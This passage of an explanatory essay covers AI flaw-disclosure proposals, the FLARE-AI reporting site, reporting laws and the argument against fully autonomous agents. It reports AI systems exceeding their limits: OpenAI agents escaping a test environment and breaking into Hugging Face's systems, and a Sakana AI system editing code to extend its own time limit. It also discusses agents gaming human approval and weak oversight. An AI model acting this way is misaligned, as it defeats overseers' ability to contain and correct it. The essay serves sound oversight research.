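Second, developers should set up reporting programmes, pay rewards for more than security flaws, and offer a legal safe harbor, which is a promise not to take legal action against testers unless the company has evidence that they broke its published rules. Many companies' terms of service forbid reverse engineering or automated data collection, so a recruiter who sent a model 800 test applications might break them. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) says the safe harbor should also protect testers from account bans, and that testers would have to avoid harming users, protect privacy and report responsibly.

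Third, a Disclosure Coordination Center should pass each report to everyone it affects, because similar models often share flaws. The recruiter's assistant, for example, might run on the same model as several competing products. The center would also decide how long to keep a sensitive flaw secret. But as Longpre and Appel describe it, the center would not rule on whether a company had wrongly rejected a report, which was the main job of the panel in the 2024 proposal.

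*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends much the same combination of standard reports, coordination centers and safe harbor. Cohen and Sherrets explain in *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure* that HackerOne, which runs bug bounty programmes, also supported the 2025 paper. The company sells the kind of service that the paper recommends developers use.

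### Cost, frivolous reports and misuse

Developers have reasons to hesitate. Reading reports takes time, and McGregor and colleagues compared each one at DEF CON to a small peer review. Many reports may also be trivial. Before the event, Axios reported in *The search for a new way to report AI model flaws* (2024) that companies often heard about tricks too obscure to matter at scale. Two years later, Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI testing company Humane Intelligence, raised the same concern, according to Knight's *You Can Now Sound the Alarm on AI Behaving Badly* (2026).

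McGregor and colleagues propose running low-effort checks first and filtering reporters by their track record, as security platforms already do. Cattell and colleagues would also have software confirm that a problem exists before a person reviews it. These measures should help with the volume of reports, but they favour experienced testers over someone a chatbot has harmed once, who has no track record and can't run hundreds of prompts.

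Misuse is harder to deal with. Publishing a flaw can help attackers before the developer has fixed it, and a central store of unfixed flaws would be a target for theft. Delaying publication reduces the first risk, but a flaw that affects a dozen companies has to be reported to all of them, and any of them could leak it. A malicious user might also claim to be a tester. The proposed safe harbor covers only people who follow the rules, so it wouldn't protect someone who harmed real users, but companies would still have to distinguish testers from malicious users.

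### What has come of it

Ghosh led the development of FLARE-AI, the reporting website listed on his profile, with Shayne Longpre, Elaine Zhu and Carson Ezell. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) describes it as the result of the earlier proposals and the DEF CON trial.

In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) first compared 12 existing systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Three of the systems allowed anonymous reports, and the forms ranged from 7 to 53 fields. Some systems accepted only a narrow range of flaws. Google, for example, distinguished four kinds of prompt attack but accepted only three in its reward programme. The researchers estimate that reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more of filling in forms.

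FLARE-AI replaces these forms with one with six required fields and up to 30 in all. It asks whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether someone could exploit it, then shows only the relevant questions. It doesn't accept child sexual abuse material, which can be illegal even to possess as evidence, and directs reporters to the authorities instead. It produces a machine-readable report that the reporter can download or send to several organisations at once. The site doesn't store reports centrally, which leaves less data for thieves to steal.

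It also defines a flaw more broadly than the 2024 proposal did, as anything that allows a violation of an "explicit or implicit policy" on safety, security or other undesirable effects. A company can no longer escape a report by writing a vague model card, but people will disagree more about what counts as an implicit policy.

The site launched in July 2026 as a demonstration, when only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports from it. Some reports can go to the CERT Coordination Center, which has long coordinated fixes for software vulnerabilities. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, the center's experts will review FLARE-AI reports and, where warranted, contact every affected company. They can also issue numbers in the vulnerability catalogue, which suits a jailbreak that exposes private data better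 than it suits the recruiter's report. Longpre and colleagues leave to future research whether FLARE-AI increases reporting or speeds up fixes.

The site can't give anyone legal protection, and Longpre and colleagues still call safe harbor "essential". In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) wrote in August that researchers lacked a safe and reliable way to tell AI companies about jailbreaks. Of the three proposals from 2025, the standard report now exists, the coordination center partly exists, and safe harbor has made the least visible progress.

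### Rules from government, tools from the public

Ghosh had already considered who should make the rules in *Dual Governance* (2023), written with Dhanya Lakshmi. They compared central regulation of generative AI with crowdsourced safety tools, which the public and researchers build for themselves. They noted that critics call regulation unclear, inconsistent and hard to apply across borders, and say that it restricts innovation and competition. Crowdsourced tools avoid some of these problems but provide too little oversight and are hard to enforce. Ghosh and Lakshmi therefore proposed combining the two in the United States.

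Flaw disclosure shows why one might want both volunteers and government involved. Volunteers can find flaws and build a website to report them, but they can't make a company read the reports. A government can, but it is unlikely to anticipate everything a few hundred hackers will try.

State laws at the end of 2026 rely mainly on developers to report incidents. California's SB 53 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and from January 2027 New York's RAISE Act will require them to do so within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). These deadlines don't help when the developer hasn't noticed the incident. In 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test and took more than 17,000 actions before Hugging Face contained them. OpenAI didn't realise for several days that its agents were responsible, according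 to the Oman Observer opinion column *Warning lights on AI are blinking again*.

Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, as Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). This comes closer to Ghosh's view that developers shouldn't be the only judges of their own models. But Cattell and colleagues criticised policies built around periodic audits because such policies give users no structured way to report what they find between audits. The differences between the states also illustrate the inconsistency that *Dual Governance* describes. And a gap between men and women in interview recommendations probably wouldn't count as a critical safety incident, so the recruiter's report would still depend on the company's goodwill.

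Bills in Congress propose both voluntary and mandatory reporting. The *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2026), introduced in June, is closest to Ghosh's proposals, and Knight reports that members of the FLARE-AI group advised on it. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) run a voluntary reporting programme and, according to Knight, set standards and keep a central database. It is unclear how much the bill would help outsiders, because *Ross, Hurd, Beyer Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Strengthen AI Security*, from Rep. Deborah Ross's office, describes it as a way for developers to disclose vulnerabilities in their own models. A rival bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would require developers to tell the Commerce Department about dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents within seven days, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill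 Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). Congress may not pass a new law. At a House subcommittee hearing on 2 December, members suggested that existing legislation might be enough, according to White's *US House subcommittee weighs AI policy options amid growing cyber incidents*.

### Speaking for Hugging Face

Ghosh also helps write advice to governments for his employer, Hugging Face. In June 2024 he worked on its response to NIST's AI 600-1, a guide to managing the risks of generative AI. He called it his first policy response and credited his colleagues Irene Solaiman and Yacine Jernite with guiding him. That September he led the response to AI 800-1, draft guidance on preventing the misuse of powerful models. Ghosh says the aim was to protect open-source AI while supporting effective safety practices. In March 2025 the company answered the White House's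 request for ideas for its AI Action Plan, arguing that open models and open science make AI more efficient, more secure and easier to adopt. Ghosh wrote that "we" had submitted that response, so his share of the work is unclear.

Hugging Face lists all three among its policy materials, so they are best read as the company's position, even where Ghosh led the writing. The academic papers on flaw disclosure express the views of their authors, many of whom work outside Hugging Face.

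Ghosh's press comments on California's SB 1047 are his own, though he made them while working for the company. The bill would have placed safety duties on developers of the largest models. In August 2024, he told the French newspaper *Les Echos* that it might have a chilling effect on open-source AI. The governor vetoed it the next month. In April 2025, Ghosh spoke to Politico about the bill and the need for "proportional liability mechanisms", which suggests he objected to how the bill assigned responsibility rather than to liability itself.

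Hugging Face's business depends on people publishing and using open models, so it benefits commercially when the law puts few burdens on those who publish them. Still, the difficulty behind the argument is real. A duty to control later use is much harder to meet for a developer that has published a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) than for a company that runs its model on its own servers, because the developer can't take back the copies or see what people do with them. But the developer also can't repair those copies when someone reports a flaw, which makes testing before release more important for open models.

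## Why does he argue against fully autonomous agents, and does the argument hold?

A flaw report describes something that has already happened. If a chatbot gives a bad answer, the user can ignore it, but by the time someone notices an AI agent's mistake, the agent may have sent money or deleted files. In February 2025, Ghosh and his Hugging Face colleagues Margaret Mitchell, Sasha Luccioni and Giada Pistilli argued that developers should not build fully autonomous agents. Mitchell was the paper's first author and Ghosh its second. The four revised the paper that October.

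In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue that an AI agent poses more risk the more control people hand to it. They define an agent as software that can create "context-specific plans in non-deterministic environments", meaning that it plans to suit the situation, in settings where the same action won't always have the same result. They accept semi-autonomous agents, over which people keep some control, but reject fully autonomous ones, which they define as systems that can write and run their own code "beyond predefined constraints".

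### One invoice at five levels

The authors sort systems into five levels, adapted from a Hugging Face blog post about smolagents, the company's library for building agents. Suppose a company receives a $4,000 invoice from a supplier:

| Level | What the model does | What people still control |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Summarises the invoice for a clerk | Everything that happens next |
| Router | Decides whether the invoice goes to the payment queue or the query queue | How each queue works |
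| Tool call | Chooses the payment function and fills in the amount and account number | What gets done, but not how |
| Multi-step agent | Finds the order, emails the supplier about a discrepancy, pays, and decides when the job is finished | Which functions exist |
| Fully autonomous agent | Finds that no function works with the supplier's new payment site, so writes and runs a program that does | Nothing: the system is in control |

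The model can already send money to the wrong account at the third level. Some of the paper's examples of harm don't need full autonomy either. Mitchell and colleagues warn that an agent connected to a bank account could drain it, and that an outsider could hijack an agent to steal confidential information. A multi-step agent could do both with ordinary functions. The levels describe who decides what the program does next, not how much damage it can do. An agent that writes code but can reach only one spreadsheet may be safer than a simpler one with the company's bank details.

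### Fourteen values

To compare the levels, the authors collected statements about agents from research papers, product marketing, industry surveys, case studies and news articles. They sorted the benefits and harms into 14 values, then judged how each one changes as autonomy rises. They marked nine as carrying more risk: accuracy, consistency, flexibility, humanlikeness, privacy, safety, security, trust and truthfulness. They marked the other five (assistiveness, efficiency, equity, relevance and sustainability) as mixed, because autonomy could increase both benefits and risks. A table in the appendix instead marks equity as carrying more risk and humanlikeness as mixed.

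On safety, they worry that harmless steps can combine into something harmful, and no one can check every combination in advance. People write guardrails for the actions they foresee, but an agent can keep creating processes those guardrails don't cover, or perhaps one that overrides them. An agent that operates a computer through the screen, as a person would, can also delete files or spend money without triggering a warning.

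The top level differs most clearly from the rest in security. At the first four levels, developers control the code that the agent can use, so they can block it from contacting outsiders, for instance. An agent that writes new code may find a route they didn't think to block. The company in the example could limit its payment function to approved suppliers, but that wouldn't help if the agent wrote its own payment program.

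Misplaced trust makes these risks worse. People are more likely to believe a system's mistakes if it is usually right, so a clerk who has seen an agent pay 500 invoices correctly may not check the next one closely.

Mitchell and colleagues also cite a nuclear false alarm. They write that in 1980, computers wrongly indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations, and people discovered the error only by comparing different warning systems. (The article they cite is about a false alarm in 1979.) The incident is a good reason to keep people between a warning and a missile launch. It is weaker evidence about agents, because the computers raised an alarm but didn't plan or carry out a response. In addition, the human check worked because people had a second source of information, which someone supervising an agent may not have.

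The authors recommend that developers and users adopt clear levels of autonomy, that developers and policymakers create reliable ways for people to limit and override agents, and that researchers find ways to verify that an agent stays within its limits. Mitchell also said in an interview for the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Coming Age of Agentic AI* that advances in security and privacy weren't keeping up with agents. The authors don't recommend a ban, and they don't explain who would stop a company that built a fully autonomous agent anyway.

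In March 2025, the four authors made their case to a wider audience with *Why handing over total control to AI agents would be a huge mistake*, an op-ed for MIT Technology Review. They also promoted open-source agent systems, which outsiders can inspect. This would help outsiders check a developer's claims about human control. Their example was smolagents, which lets developers run agents in sandboxes, closed-off environments that limit what code can reach. But anyone who downloads open-source software can remove its limits. The authors were also recommending their own employer's product.

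### How strong is the evidence?

The 14-value analysis lists people's hopes and fears about agents. It doesn't measure how often agents cause harm at any level of autonomy. The count of nine against five means little, because it depends on how the authors divided up the values. Accuracy overlaps with truthfulness, and privacy with security, so merging each pair would reduce the nine to seven. The reasoning is also thin in places. On humanlikeness, for example, the authors write that every level carries the same benefits and risks, which gives no reason to expect more risk at the highest level.

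A direct test would give one model the same tasks at several levels of autonomy, then count errors, losses and completed tasks. Ghosh has called for independent evaluation of this kind in his other work. Without such a test, the claim that risk rises with autonomy is a reasonable expectation that still needs testing. Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025) already cite it as a finding in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, where they write that the 2025 analysis "observed" risks increasing with autonomy.

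The expectation is most convincing for worst cases. An agent that can do everything a simpler agent can, and more, has more ways to cause a disaster. But it might make fewer mistakes in routine work, because it can write a program that fits the job instead of using an unsuitable function. The worst case should probably be decisive for missiles, but a company processing invoices might reasonably accept a small risk of a larger loss in return for fewer routine errors, especially if its bank capped each payment.

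The authors say they found "no clear benefit" in full autonomy. Yet their appendix lists several possible benefits of it, including complete automation of complex processes and breakthrough solutions to environmental problems. They may mean that no benefit clearly outweighs the risks, but they don't estimate the size of either.

### Which agents does the argument cover?

The table of levels defines full autonomy as creating and running new code, while the text adds the qualifier "beyond predefined constraints". Without that qualifier, the paper would object to a large part of today's software industry.

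If running new code is enough to make an agent fully autonomous, such agents are already in wide use. Coding agents routinely write and run programs, as do many agents built with smolagents. On this reading, the authors' employer distributes a tool for building agents that the authors say no one should build. People also give agents broad access to their own machines. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on a user's computer and acts on its own initiative, spread rapidly after its release in November 2025, according to Krebs on Security (2026).

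If the code must also go beyond set limits, an agent in a secure sandbox isn't fully autonomous, however much code it writes. The authors probably meant this, since they praised sandboxes in the op-ed. This reading is also much easier to accept, because few developers would defend an agent with no limits at all. But it means that whether an agent counts as fully autonomous depends on whether its limits hold.

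Limits on an agent don't always hold. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) recount a 2024 test in which the company Sakana AI put a time limit on experiments run by its system for automating research. When experiments ran over, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. A limit that an agent can rewrite is a weak constraint. A payment cap set by the bank is stronger because the agent can't change it by editing its own code.

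The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 had first escaped a test environment, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. The breach supports the worry that limits on agents can fail, since that environment was meant to contain them. But one incident can't show that risk rises with each level of autonomy. A rule that banned only unconfined agents might not have prevented the breach either, because OpenAI could have said beforehand that its agents were confined. AI also helped the defenders. Hugging Face said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had detected and analysed the intrusion largely with its own AI.

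Adewumi and colleagues, at Luleå University of Technology in Sweden, define fully autonomous AI differently, as AI that can develop its own objectives without responsible human oversight. The agent that writes a payment program wouldn't qualify, because its objective is still to pay the invoice it was given.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, sorts agents by the user's role. From the least autonomous agents to the most, the roles are operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. A developer can build an agent for any of these roles with the same model and tools. If a clerk had to approve every program before it ran, the invoice agent would be below the top of this scale but still at the top of Mitchell and colleagues' table.

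The essay separates autonomy from agency, which depends partly on the tools an agent has. An agent that can use only a calculator has little agency, but it is highly autonomous if it runs all day without supervision. The distinction is useful because anyone assessing risk needs to know both what an agent can reach and whether a person is checking its work. The essay also proposes that an independent body issue certificates describing how autonomously an agent behaves. That would suit Ghosh's preference for outside evaluation better than a label chosen by the developer.

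### Can people stay in control?

Mitchell and colleagues prefer agents that leave people some control, but this helps only if those people can catch mistakes. Suppose a manager approves the plan "pay the supplier $4,000" and the agent then enters the wrong account number. The manager reviewed the payment but never saw the account number. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes the same problem, in which someone who approves a high-level plan can't catch a low-level error.

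Passi and Singh studied oversight in a computational biology laboratory for Data & Society, a research institute. In one test, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have calculated averages for each fly and then averaged those across the group, but it used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to be typical, so the answer fell within the accepted range. The researchers found the mistake only when they checked how the agent had done the work.

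Such checks can take a long time. In another study that Passi and Singh describe, five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. Passi and Singh argue that to oversee an agent, people need to know what it can and can't do, see clearly what it is doing, have real control over it, and be able to intervene in time. Companies often provide a pause button or an approval prompt, but these are of little use to someone who can't tell when to use them. That person may still take the blame when something goes wrong.

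Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi took up the problem in August 2026 in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. Because of who wrote it, the paper isn't independent of the Data & Society research. They argue that overseeing agents makes people worse at overseeing them. A clerk who approves hundreds of payments stops reading them closely, and one who no longer processes invoices by hand gradually loses the skill to spot a bad one. If the developer then trains the agent on those approvals as evidence of good work, the agent may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to approve.

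They propose changes to both software and working practices. The clerk could record a decision before seeing the agent's, and regularly process some invoices without help. The company could plant a few false invoices to check whether the clerk notices them, and assign approval to someone who doesn't gain from approving quickly. The authors acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the data to judge staff performance.

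One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they learned how far to trust search engines. The authors reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent asks permission to act, often in the middle of a long plan. This difference is real, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt. Much of the evidence comes from older kinds of automation, chatbots, and users' own accounts of losing concentration. The authors also have not tested whether their proposals, used together, improve oversight of agents.

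If they are right, full autonomy is an awkward place for the 2025 paper to draw the line. A multi-step agent whose reviewer approves everything is only nominally under human control, and avoiding fully autonomous agents wouldn't fix that. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi ask developers and employers to support reviewers better. One could also conclude that companies shouldn't use even semi-autonomous agents for high-stakes work that no one can properly review.

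### The case for autonomy, and the dispute over AGI

The practical case for autonomy is that agents lose much of their value if users must review every action, as Passi and Singh acknowledge. Mitchell and colleagues discuss more ambitious arguments in their 2025 paper. Some researchers think building fully autonomous agents would help explain human intelligence, or that powerful AI could offset human error and irrationality. Others expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), often described as AI that matches people at most intellectual work, to be fully autonomous. Supporters hope AGI could help with climate change and hunger and bring large economic gains.

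The authors reply that if anyone develops AGI, people should always keep some control over it. This restates their position without quite answering the objection. If the benefits come from a system acting faster or more widely than people can supervise, keeping control means giving up some of those benefits. How much depends on what "some control" means, which they don't specify.

Ghosh and Mitchell also helped write a paper that questions the pursuit of AGI itself. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, argue that the idea makes it harder for researchers to choose good goals. Ghosh is sixth of its 16 authors. They describe six traps that they think talk of AGI makes worse:

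- **Illusion of consensus:** people use the same term and overlook their disagreement about what it means
- **Supercharging bad science:** vague concepts lead to claims that are hard to test
- **Presuming value-neutrality:** researchers treat political and ethical choices as purely technical
- **Goal lottery:** money, fashion or luck determines the goal instead of its merit
- **Generality debt:** developers rely on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it should do
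- **Normalised exclusion:** affected communities and experts from other fields have no say

OpenAI illustrates the first and fourth traps. Publicly, it defined AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. According to press reports that the authors cite, its agreement with Microsoft instead tied AGI to generating at least $100 billion in profits. A researcher might support one of these goals but not the other.

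Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend that researchers set specific goals, pursue many of them at once, and include more communities and disciplines in choosing them. They argue that a better definition of AGI would not be enough, because people value AGI largely as a single vision for the whole field, which conflicts with having many goals, and because the term attracts hype however carefully researchers define it. They concede, though, that some proposed definitions avoid some of the traps. If the field must have one overall goal, they think it should be to support and benefit human beings. That goal is hardly more specific than AGI, but it directs attention to whether a technology helps anyone.

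Their advice to be specific also applies to the argument against full autonomy. Mitchell and colleagues use "fully autonomous" for agents that run their own code beyond set limits, Adewumi and colleagues use it for AI that develops its own objectives, and the Knight essay's highest level of autonomy is an agent whose user only observes. People could agree that no one should build "fully autonomous agents" and still disagree about whether the coding agent on their own computer is one.
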